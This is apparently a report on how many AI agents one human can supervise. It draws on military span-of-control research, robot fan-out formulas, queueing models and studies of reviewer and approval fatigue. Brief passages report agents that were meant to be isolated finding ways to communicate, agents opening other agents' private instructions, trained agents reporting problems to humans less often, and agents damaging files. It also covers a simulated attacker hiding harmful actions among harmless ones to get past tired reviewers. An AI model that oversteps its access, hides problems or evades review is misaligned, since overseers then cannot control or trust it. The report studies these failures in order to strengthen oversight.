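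Going from four agents to eight raised the number of handovers in this chain from three to seven. That is a reason for a smaller team, but the supervisor could also have kept all eight agents and made one responsible for the rounding rule. The supervisor would first have to notice that the rule needed an owner, which gets harder as handovers increase.

Destefanis and Aste point out that each agent actively messaged two to five others, close to the spans that Graicunas and others proposed for people. They warn against treating this as a shared mental limit, because the number changed with the task. The programs were small and artificial. No human supervised the teams, so the experiment measures coordination among subordinates, not the load on a leader.

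### Central direction and free communication

A supervisor can leave coordination to the agents or have one agent direct the others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four multi-agent designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent design, agents worked without communicating, and a program combined their answers without checking them. In the centralised design, one agent divided the work and checked the results. In the decentralised design, agents debated with one another. In the hybrid design, one agent directed the others, which also sent some messages directly to one another.

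| Design | Tasks failed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Estimated error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 53.7% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 52.3% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 515% | 5.1 |

A turn is one round of reasoning and response. The last column estimates, from records of the agents' steps, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The seventeenfold figure for independent agents refers to this extra work, not to failed tasks. Their failure rate was about 1.2 times that of a single agent.

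Central direction brought the failure rate back down to about that of a single agent, but it took nearly four times as many turns. These averages give little reason to use a team, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63 per cent of the time and single agents 35 per cent, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent teams succeeded 17 per cent of the time and single agents 57 per cent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see.

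The agents in the independent design all contributed to one answer, so the design shows what can happen when agents' work has to fit together and nobody checks that it does. It does not test agents with separate jobs.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that agents have too little capacity left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. This was partly because every design had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a larger team received a smaller share. An organisation that can pay for more computing doesn't face the same limit, although it still pays for the extra turns. The models tested date from 2025, and later ones may coordinate better. But teams tended to help less on tasks that a single agent already did well, so better models may also make teams less useful.

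Training can improve coordination. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation, with one agent as "CEO" and up to eight specialists, and rewarded every agent for the joint result. With eight specialists, the trained model beat a single copy of itself on 12 of 16 benchmarks, though not on coding. The same arrangement lowered the scores of each of two other models on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Most of the trained model's gain came from extra computation, since a single agent allowed to produce as much output recovered about four fifths of it. The organisation's main advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in roughly a third of the estimated time.

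During this training, the agents also began to create layers of management. In software-building tasks, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. A human who directs only the "CEO" could leave much of the coordination to these layers, but would then depend on what the agents reported. Zarov and colleagues found that the agents almost always refused harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report a problem to humans as training went on. The researchers suspect, but did not show, that this happened because training never rewarded such reports.

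### Checking that agents are really separate

The low count of relationships for separate tasks is correct only if the agents can't affect each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case where they could. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Anyone who estimated the supervisory load from the plan would have counted no relationships between the agents.

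Smaller teams can cross such boundaries too. In 129 of the main runs by Destefanis and Aste, agents opened another agent's private instructions without being asked. Destefanis and Aste then ran 244 more trials, in which they moved the real files elsewhere and put harmless, marked copies in their place. In 66 per cent of these trials, an agent opened the copy of another agent's instructions.

A supervisor can use the same method to test whether agents stay within their own tasks. The method can't prove that they do, because the researchers' logs didn't record files that agents opened through typed system commands. The supervisor should also check which storage, accounts and network services the agents share, since any of these may let them exchange information. Agents can also interfere with each other without communicating, for example when two edit the same customer's record.

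Some of the relationships may be with agents outside the team. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when agents deal with those of other organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. If a supervisor's five agents each negotiate with a different supplier's agent, the supervisor has five more relationships to watch and no authority over the suppliers' agents.

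## The supervisor's attention and decision time under danger

Each relationship a supervisor has to watch takes attention, and people mostly solve difficult problems one at a time. When two subordinates bring questions at once, one has to wait. If each subordinate needs a decision every ten minutes and each decision takes the supervisor one minute, five subordinates fill half of the supervisor's time and ten fill all of it.

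Subordinates ask their leader more questions when they are in danger. If each one needs a decision every five minutes in a fight, and each decision takes a minute, five subordinates take up all of the leader's time. They also need the answers sooner. A team leader who asks which side of a building to approach can wait five minutes on a quiet patrol, but not while someone is shooting at his men. The limit of eight men that the officers at Fort Benning adopted in 1946 also depended on how far a voice carries, but even with a perfect radio, a leader would still have too many questions to answer.

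### Miller's seven items

The psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reviewed experiments on how much people can take in at once. People could usually tell apart about seven tones or repeat back about seven digits. According to Ford and colleagues, some researchers reasoned by analogy that if people can keep about seven objects in mind, perhaps they can direct about seven subordinates.

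Research on groups pointed to a lower number. In a 1984 management textbook, Koontz, O'Donnell and Weihrich concluded from studies done in the 1950s that groups of five rated highest for cohesion, and inferred that they were the most effective. Consultants speculated that this also reflected a limit on what people can process, and advised managers to supervise no more than five people. But cohesion is about the bonds between members, so this "rule of five" is poor evidence for a limit on a leader's attention.

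The analogy with Miller's experiments is weak too. His subjects had to work from memory, whereas a leader can write things down and turn to one subordinate at a time. Miller also pointed out that an item has no fixed size. People who can repeat only about seven unrelated letters can repeat many more if the letters form words. Similarly, a company commander can think of a platoon of about forty soldiers as one item.

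Ford and colleagues consider the rule of five outdated. They cite research since the late 1970s that found people can get round these limits when tasks are similar, procedures are standard and the organisation makes communication clear. In one of these studies, from 1977, Schneider and Shiffrin had people search for particular characters among others. After long practice with targets that never changed, adding more characters hardly slowed the search. Standard military reports apply the same principle by giving the same facts in the same order, so that an experienced leader quickly notices an unusual report.

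None of this implies a fixed number of subordinates. A supervisor might follow eight similar supply convoys comfortably but struggle with two unrelated emergencies. Practice also helps most in situations that resemble the ones practised, and an enemy has reason to create different ones.

### Stress, fatigue and narrowed attention

The Army uses the term "friction" for the accumulation of chance errors, unexpected difficulties and confusion in combat. Ford and colleagues argue that a large number of subordinate units can add to friction, which wears down the energy and problem-solving ability of even the best commanders. They did not measure this effect, though the battalion commanders they interviewed rated a complex environment as a much greater burden than division officers did.

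Even a small loss of speed matters when a leader is nearly fully occupied. Suppose ten subordinates each need one decision every ten minutes. If fatigue lengthens each decision from one minute to a minute and a half, the leader has fifteen minutes of work to do in every ten. Questions pile up until somebody stops asking or acts without an answer.

Stress can also affect what a leader notices. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that strong emotion narrows the range of cues people use. This may help someone with a single urgent task, but a leader with six subordinates may concentrate on the one under fire and miss that another has stopped reporting.

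Studies of people operating simulated equipment suggest roughly how much of a supervisor's time should be kept free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that figure, a leader who could just keep up with ten subordinates should have seven. Too little work is also a problem, because bored operators stop paying attention. Nobody in these studies was in physical danger, so they may understate how much spare time a commander in combat needs.

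### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study robot operators have expressed the argument about attention as a formula for fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep usefully at work. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives fan-out from two durations.

A robot's performance tends to decline after the operator stops attending to it, for example because it reaches an obstacle. Its neglect time is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable level. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. One full cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the robot occupies the operator only during the second part. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes is therefore:

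interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all of the operator's time:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. If it works for only four minutes, the fan-out is 5. The added one is the robot the operator is attending to. If robots stop while they receive instructions, only nine of the ten are working at any time.

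Interaction time includes more than giving a command. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts:

- checking all the robots and choosing which one to help
- recalling what that robot was doing and what its problem is
- working out a solution
- entering the command

With more robots, the operator has more to check and more situations to recall. An interaction time measured with one robot is therefore too short for a team of ten, and the formula will overestimate how many robots one operator can supervise.

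Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long they ran without help. In practice, the robots ran alone for much less time, because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust a robot to find its way. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops or receives another. An organisation that estimates a span from how long an AI agent can run alone could likewise set it too wide, since a careful supervisor may check on the agent much sooner.

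*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model and reports that it is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. The older formula is still useful for seeing what would raise or lower a span.

### Robot races

Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula by having people guide simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Some early participants took the payment without trying very hard. The researchers then brought in groups of eight who raced one another for prizes, and the results became higher and more consistent.

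Each person had 18 robots and ten targets to find. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots tried to slide past it, and "plan" robots could see nearby obstacles and choose a way around them. In one version, people had a smaller display and had to scroll around the maze.

| Type of robot | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small display |
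|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.84 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 3.36 | 2.94 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 9.09 | 5.11 | 3.97 |

People could run several times as many robots when the robots were more capable. Harder terrain and a worse display both reduced the number, and terrain reduced it most for the planning robots. In the Army's squad trials, hard terrain also interfered with sight and hearing, but in the mazes it reduced the number only because the robots needed help more often.

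Speed had a similar effect. When the simple robots moved twice as fast, they ran into obstacles sooner, and the fan-out fell from 2.54 to 1.21. At three times the original speed it was 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. This resembles the problem of decision time in combat, where a leader can handle fewer subordinates when the same events arrive faster.

A smaller fan-out doesn't always mean less work gets done. Bounce robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at the lowest speed and 1.62 at five times that speed. Multiplying speed by the number of robots in motion shows that the fast robots together covered about 80 per cent more ground. An organisation that only tries to maximise its span could choose slow subordinates and get less done.

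The formula held only roughly. All the robots had the same controls, so it should have implied the same interaction time for every type. It did in the first two sets of races, within the limits of the data, but with the small display the implied time was clearly longer for the simple robots. For the bounce robots, the implied time fell as speed rose and people ran fewer of them, as one would expect if checking and switching take longer with a larger team.

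### Machines that wait

The basic formula assumes that the operator helps every machine the moment it needs help. In practice, a machine may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both waiting times to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a neglect time of nine minutes, an interaction time of one minute and a waiting time of two minutes, the estimate falls from 10 to 4 (9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1).

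They measured these waits with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew their planned routes by themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed one half-hour session with seven such changes and another with thirteen.

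Three people used each of four displays. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Interactions took 82 seconds on average and waits in the queue 35 seconds, but problems went unnoticed for an average of 264 seconds. Failure to notice accounted for 63 per cent of all delay in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Counting the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The reduction was 36 per cent even with the display that fired automatically, because operators failed to notice aircraft that needed a new plan.

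Unexpectedly, users of the display with warnings became so absorbed in preventing future busy periods that they lost track of what the aircraft were doing, and long queues built up. This is an example of attention narrowing without physical danger, although only three people used that display. The result also suggests that an alarm can reduce a supervisor's span if it draws attention away from more important problems.

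Queues form even when the supervisor notices everything, because questions arrive at uneven intervals. The standard queueing model of one repairer looking after several machines shows how quickly queues grow. In the next table, each decision takes one minute on average. Subordinates work an average of nine minutes between questions in calm conditions and four minutes in danger, and all these times vary randomly.

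| Subordinates | Supervisor busy, calm | Average wait, calm | Supervisor busy, danger | Average wait, danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 0.4 min | 69% | 0.8 min |
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 min | 80% | 1.2 min |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 min | 97% | 3.3 min |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 min | 99% | 5.1 min |

Under the basic formula, a supervisor can have ten subordinates in calm conditions and five in danger. But in danger, five subordinates wait over a minute on average for the supervisor to start on each question. If a minute is the longest acceptable average wait, the supervisor can have only four. Four resembles a military span only by coincidence, since other assumptions about the times would give other numbers.

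The table also shows that waiting time grows with team size, which makes the corrected formula harder to apply. A wait measured with four machines is too short for estimating how a team of ten would do. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. The safest method is to measure waits with a team of about the intended size.

### One commander and a hundred robots

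Cummings and Mitchell report that people in earlier simulations controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. OFFSET, a later research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), put far more vehicles under one person. It sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at military training sites, where they searched for targets and dealt with simulated enemies.

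*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's results from the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two people took turns commanding the whole swarm, each wearing a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town.

An algorithm used data from body-worn sensors to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. It classed 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders still completed their missions.

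The result is impressive, but it comes from two people who had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The workload algorithm was trained on a laboratory task that simulated supervising a single aircraft, so its threshold may not suit swarm command. Other people changed the batteries and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. A second OFFSET team, which describes its work in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), set itself the even harder goal of having one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

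### Commanding a swarm as a few groups

The commanders at Fort Campbell directed a hundred robots without steering them, since the vehicles found their own routes. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that assigned groups of vehicles to tasks such as searching the outside of a building. The commander started each phase with a signal and could then change tasks or add new ones. If the commander asked for a building to be searched without naming any vehicles, software called the dispatcher chose suitable ones nearby.

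An illustration in the paper shows six groups setting off at once. If six groups contained a hundred vehicles in total, the commander's span would be six in military terms, because software directs the vehicles within each group. This is the same solution as dividing a squad into fire teams, except that the intermediate leaders are programs. It also resembles Miller's observation about letters and words, since the commander thinks of each group as one item.

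Swarm designers deliberately accept some of the inflexibility that the U.S. Army warns about when a commander has too many units. This does little harm when the vehicles in a group are interchangeable and losing one hardly matters, but it would do more if the commander had six platoons of soldiers in different situations.

Grouping works only if few vehicles need individual help. If each of a hundred vehicles needs one minute of the commander's attention every five hours, that takes 20 minutes of every hour. If each needs a minute every hour, the commander has 100 minutes of work to do every hour. The OFFSET system avoided much of this work by giving vehicles a safe response to common problems. Drones that had finished their task or been disabled flew back to the launch area and landed without the commander's input, and ground robots that had finished waited where they were.

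### When the number of machines changes

The most recent experiments test how machines joining or leaving a team affects the operator. For *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 people online to watch seven-second clips of simulated drones flying in a flock. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. The flocks had 4 to 24 drones, and their size often changed from one clip to the next.

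Adding or removing two drones made little difference to accuracy. But people tended to report a higher workload when a flock had just shrunk to a certain size than when it had been that size all along. After a small increase, they tended to report the same workload or less. With changes of eight or more, these differences in workload faded. Accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases. One participant said having fewer drones was a relief but the changes were "throwing me off".

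Hunt and colleagues suggest adding machines a few at a time and removing many at once. If they are right, an overloaded supervisor with eight subordinates may get little immediate relief from handing over one or two. But the effects were modest and came from clips lasting only seconds, so they are weak evidence about fatigue over a whole shift. The task also tested only monitoring, which software can often do, and not the harder work of deciding how to respond to a problem.

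Hunt and colleagues also think it impractical to set one swarm size for everyone, because the number a person can manage depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves. Psychologists reached much the same conclusion about the rule of five.

### The substitution test

A supervisor's limited attention is still a reason for narrow spans when machines replace soldiers. People in these experiments reached a limit on how many simulated robots or aircraft they could supervise, even though the machines had no fear, no need for encouragement and no careers, and the maze robots never broke down. In most of the races, the limit was below six.

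The span can change a great deal, because neglect time depends on the subordinate. With 35 per cent obstacles, people could keep about three and a half times as many robots moving if the robots could plan than if they were simple ones. AI agents that solve more of their own problems should widen a span in the same way, as well-trained soldiers do.

The speed of AI agents has the opposite effect. If an agent takes five minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour, it may have questions for its supervisor twelve times as often. Richard and colleagues describe Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to scan military systems continuously and present commanders with options. Such agents can produce options much faster than a commander can weigh them.

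The delays that mattered most in the aircraft experiment may also be worse with AI agents. A supervisor can easily see on a screen that a robot is stuck at a wall, while an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may continue to produce plausible work, with no obvious sign that it needs help. Ranking questions by urgency in software would help with the queue, but software can't rank a problem that neither it nor the agent has recognised.

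Directing agents from a safe place removes some of the stress of being under fire, but not the time pressure, which depends on how fast the enemy acts or the situation changes.

### The reversed test

If an AI system leads human soldiers, limited attention is mostly no longer a reason for a narrow span of control. When ten soldiers ask questions at once, ten copies of the model can answer them. The model does not tire, and fear does not narrow its attention. The reason still holds when a human leads AI agents, so it comes mainly from the human leader's limits.

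Soldiers don't have to queue for an AI leader's attention, but decision time is still a problem because each soldier needs time to describe what is happening, listen to an answer and act on it. An AI leader that changed its orders every few seconds would overload the soldiers, who can follow only one set of instructions at a time.

Coordination also remains difficult. If ten copies each answer one soldier, they can send two soldiers through the same doorway, so the copies need a shared plan and a way to settle conflicts. When tasks depend on each other, adding copies can speed up answers but also increase the coordination needed.

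The reasons that depend on having human subordinates, such as morale, apply again. Soldiers also need teaching, but this hardly limits the span because a separate copy of the AI could teach each soldier. Physical skills may still require a human instructor who can demonstrate them.

The need for replacement leaders also returns, and jamming increases that need because it can cut soldiers off from an AI leader that is still working. Small groups, each with a trained human deputy, would then be as useful as they are now.

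The officer who put the AI system in charge is still accountable for its orders. If that officer must therefore approve every important order, the officer's attention becomes the limit, and questions that no longer wait for the squad leader wait for the officer instead. Suppose the AI system leads eight squads, each squad needs one approval every ten minutes, and each approval takes two minutes. The officer then has sixteen minutes of work in every ten and can properly oversee at most five squads, even if the AI system could lead more.

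## Setting a span for AI agents

The limit of five squads for that officer rests on assumed times. An organisation that already runs AI agents can measure such times, because its software records when an agent asked for help and when the supervisor answered. It can then set a span in six steps:

1. Drop the reasons for a narrow span that fail the substitution test.
2. Measure neglect time and interaction time from the logs of a small team doing the real work.
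3. Decide how long a request can wait before the delay does harm.
4. Calculate the largest team that keeps waits within that limit.
5. Repeat the calculation and a trial under the worst conditions the team should expect, and use the smaller number.
6. Hide known errors in the agents' work, and narrow the span if the supervisor misses too many.

### Measuring the two times

The first step usually removes morale, teaching and the allowance for casualties as reasons for a narrow span, leaving attention and decision time. If the agents' work is connected, each interaction takes longer because the supervisor has to consider the other agents too. The organisation should therefore take its measurements from a team doing connected work, not from a single agent.

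Neglect time ends when an agent needs attention, which may be well before it asks for any. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions after 30 minutes but doesn't stop to ask a question until minute 50. Its neglect time is 30 minutes, though someone reading the log would probably record 50. To find such cases, somebody has to review a sample of finished work and establish when it first went wrong.

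Interaction time includes work that doesn't appear in a log of questions and answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used AI agents to write software. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Their effort went into planning the task with the agent and splitting it into small parts beforehand, and reviewing the result afterwards. When an agent fixed a mistake, some felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else.

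If an agent works alone for 30 minutes, and planning takes 10 minutes and review takes 15, the interaction time is 25 minutes. The agent's fan-out is then 30 ÷ 25 + 1 = 2.2. If the log recorded only five of those 25 minutes, the formula would give 7.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks. Supervisors who assign longer tasks may have to check in more often. One developer found that redirecting an agent partway through a task rarely got it back on track. It was better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, which takes the supervisor a few minutes but discards all the agent's work so far.

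### Why METR's time horizon is not a neglect time

METR's time horizon is a poor substitute for the measurement because METR measures it in a skilled person's working time, and an agent may finish the same task in a small fraction of that time.

METR's stricter estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. Treating that as the neglect time gives a fan-out of about 137 if each interaction takes five minutes. But if the agent finishes the task in 30 minutes, it then needs a review and a new task, and the fan-out is 7.

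Agents fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their time horizon. Few supervisors could accept that rate, and they would also have to find out which attempts failed. The tasks used to measure the horizon are mostly software tasks, where a program can check the answer. Reid and colleagues note that agents struggle most in fields without quick checks, such as law and long-range planning, so a horizon measured on software is weak evidence of how long an agent can safely be left to draft contracts.

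### A worked example

If the measured averages are 30 minutes of neglect time and 5 minutes of interaction time, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7. That figure leaves out the queues that form when several agents need help at once.

The waiting-line model behind the earlier table of calm and dangerous conditions accounts for them. It assumes that both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones occasional, so an agent that has worked for an hour is no more likely to need help in the next minute than one that has just started.

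Call the number of agents n, the average neglect time w and the average interaction time s. The share of time for which the supervisor has nothing to do is:

idle share = 1 ÷ [1 + n(s/w) + n(n − 1)(s/w)² + … + n!(s/w)ⁿ]

The rest is the busy share. Each agent goes through a cycle of working, waiting and receiving attention, and the length of that cycle follows from how many requests the supervisor completes. Subtracting the working time and the interaction time leaves the wait:

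average wait = (n × s ÷ busy share) − w − s

For four agents, s/w is 1/6 and the sum in the square brackets is 1 + 0.667 + 0.333 + 0.111 + 0.019 = 2.13. The supervisor is idle 47 per cent of the time and busy 53 per cent, and the average wait is 4 × 5 ÷ 0.53 − 35, or about 2.7 minutes.

Suppose that in an emergency agents need help after 6 minutes on average, and the supervisor hurries, so each interaction takes 3 minutes. The fan-out falls to 6 ÷ 3 + 1 = 3.

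| Conditions | Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Agents working at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 53% | 2.7 min | 3.2 |
| Calm | 5 | 64% | 4.1 min | 3.8 |
| Calm | 7 | 81% | 7.9 min | 4.9 |
| Emergency | 2 | 60% | 1.0 min | 1.2 |
| Emergency | 3 | 79% | 2.4 min | 1.6 |
| Emergency | 4 | 90% | 4.3 min | 1.8 |
| Emergency | 7 | Over 99% | 12.1 min | 2.0 |

If the longest tolerable average wait is three minutes, the supervisor can handle four agents in calm conditions but only three in an emergency, so the span should be three. With seven agents in an emergency, each request waits about twelve minutes, and the four extra agents add less than half an agent's worth of work because most of them are waiting in the queue.

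Some requests can wait much longer than the average. With four agents in calm conditions, about one request in eleven waits more than ten minutes, and with seven agents nearly a third do. Where a ten-minute delay would do serious damage, the organisation should limit the share of requests that wait that long instead of the average wait.

Even three agents may be too many in the emergency. They keep the supervisor busy 79 per cent of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cited studies in which performance fell significantly when people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Two agents would keep the supervisor below that level. If the agents can safely pause, the organisation could run four on ordinary days and have software choose one or two to pause as soon as requests start to arrive faster, so that the supervisor doesn't have an extra decision to make as the workload rises.

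### Testing the supervisor with hidden errors

The calculated span leaves the supervisor enough time to answer, but the answers may still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

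Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Supervisors who say they are coping may therefore be missing most of the errors, so the test has to use a known number of planted errors.

People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, but some probably went into checking more carefully. If careful checking takes almost twice as long as estimated from the logs, the interaction time in the worked example rises from 5 minutes to about 9, and the fan-out falls from 7 to about 4.

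Organisations should also plant test errors after a long run of good work, when the supervisor has stopped expecting any. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one visible failure keeps people alert only briefly.

Each participant in the experiment had only one agent, yet beginners in the programming language fixed just 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A narrow span therefore doesn't guarantee careful checking. If a supervisor misses as many errors with two agents as with four, the organisation needs better automatic tests or a supervisor who knows the work better.

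A handful of planted errors is too few to show how often a supervisor misses them. At 95 per cent confidence, a supervisor who finds all of ten could still miss a quarter in the long run. Finding all of thirty lowers that to about a tenth. Whoever plants the errors must also keep a list of them and, before the work goes out, remove any that nobody found.

### What reviewers do when the work doubles

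*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study of this problem. It analyses the records of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer decided to use AI to double output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

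By the end, the 564 developers who were active for at least three months were producing, on average, 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI does not explain all of that increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI had increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

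Human reviews also became less thorough. A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but approved roughly twice as many without comment after it. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra work with quick approvals.

Approving without comment may have been reasonable for many of these changes. The company did not have to undo a larger share of them, and developers did not fix AI-written code unusually often soon after it was added. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

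Nobody there had set a span, and people coped partly by checking less. Reviews took longer, but the delays would have been worse if reviewers had read everything as carefully as before. Short queues can therefore mean that a supervisor has too many agents and has stopped checking their work closely. An organisation should track how many approvals come with a comment or correction, as well as how long requests wait.

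*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to be reviewed by a second person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few people submitting many changes.

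### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. After enough of these requests, people stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. The software professionals in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry.

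Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do, so even an attentive user could not have judged it. Because the paper covers only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often automatic approval works without causing damage.

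Fatigue also distorts measurements of interaction time. If a tired supervisor clicks through each request in one minute instead of five, they look efficient in the logs, and the fan-out in the worked example rises from 7 to 31. An organisation that trusted this figure would add agents, and the supervisor would then get more requests and read less of each one. The organisation should therefore measure interaction time only in periods when the supervisor was finding the hidden errors.

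Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, until reliability reaches 20 per cent. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64 per cent of actions it rated riskiest, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of those were never reviewed.

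The simulation had no human participants, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan says so, and presents it as a reason to run a study with people. Still, the waiting-line model does leave out tiredness, because its supervisor is as good at the fiftieth request as at the first. Four agents in the calm example make about 51 requests in an eight-hour day. An organisation can check whether that is too many by comparing how many hidden errors the supervisor finds in the first hour and in the last.

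Reviewer fatigue is also a security problem. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one harmful action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40 per cent of the time against a policy that sent most harmless actions for review. When the policy sent about a quarter of them, the attacker never succeeded at that volume.

One remedy is for agents to ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that its coding tool made 84 per cent fewer permission requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the agent can affect. This works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly. Another option is to approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each step, but the agent may not keep to its plan. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed that it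 would.

Reducing the number of requests doesn't widen the span in proportion, because the requests that disappear are mostly the easy ones and the average interaction gets longer. An organisation that changes its approval rules should remeasure both times.

### Putting an AI supervisor in between

An AI supervisor can answer the agents' routine questions, check their finished work and forward only the difficult cases to the human. Foster argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) that a person with hundreds of agents can't follow them all and must decide which deserve attention, so the rules for when an agent must stop and ask become very important.

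Some software developers already work this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25 per cent used AI to decide which changes to look at first, and 14 per cent had AI agents assign reviews to other agents. But 89 per cent checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid, which takes up some of the attention the extra layer saves.

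The saving can still be large. If an AI supervisor settles four out of five requests in the worked example, each agent needs the human every 150 minutes instead of every 30. If the remaining requests still take five minutes each, the fan-out rises from 7 to 31.

The danger is using all of that saving to add agents. Suppose one request in fifty contains a serious error, the AI supervisor forwards 90 per cent of those errors to the human, and the human catches 80 per cent of the ones forwarded.

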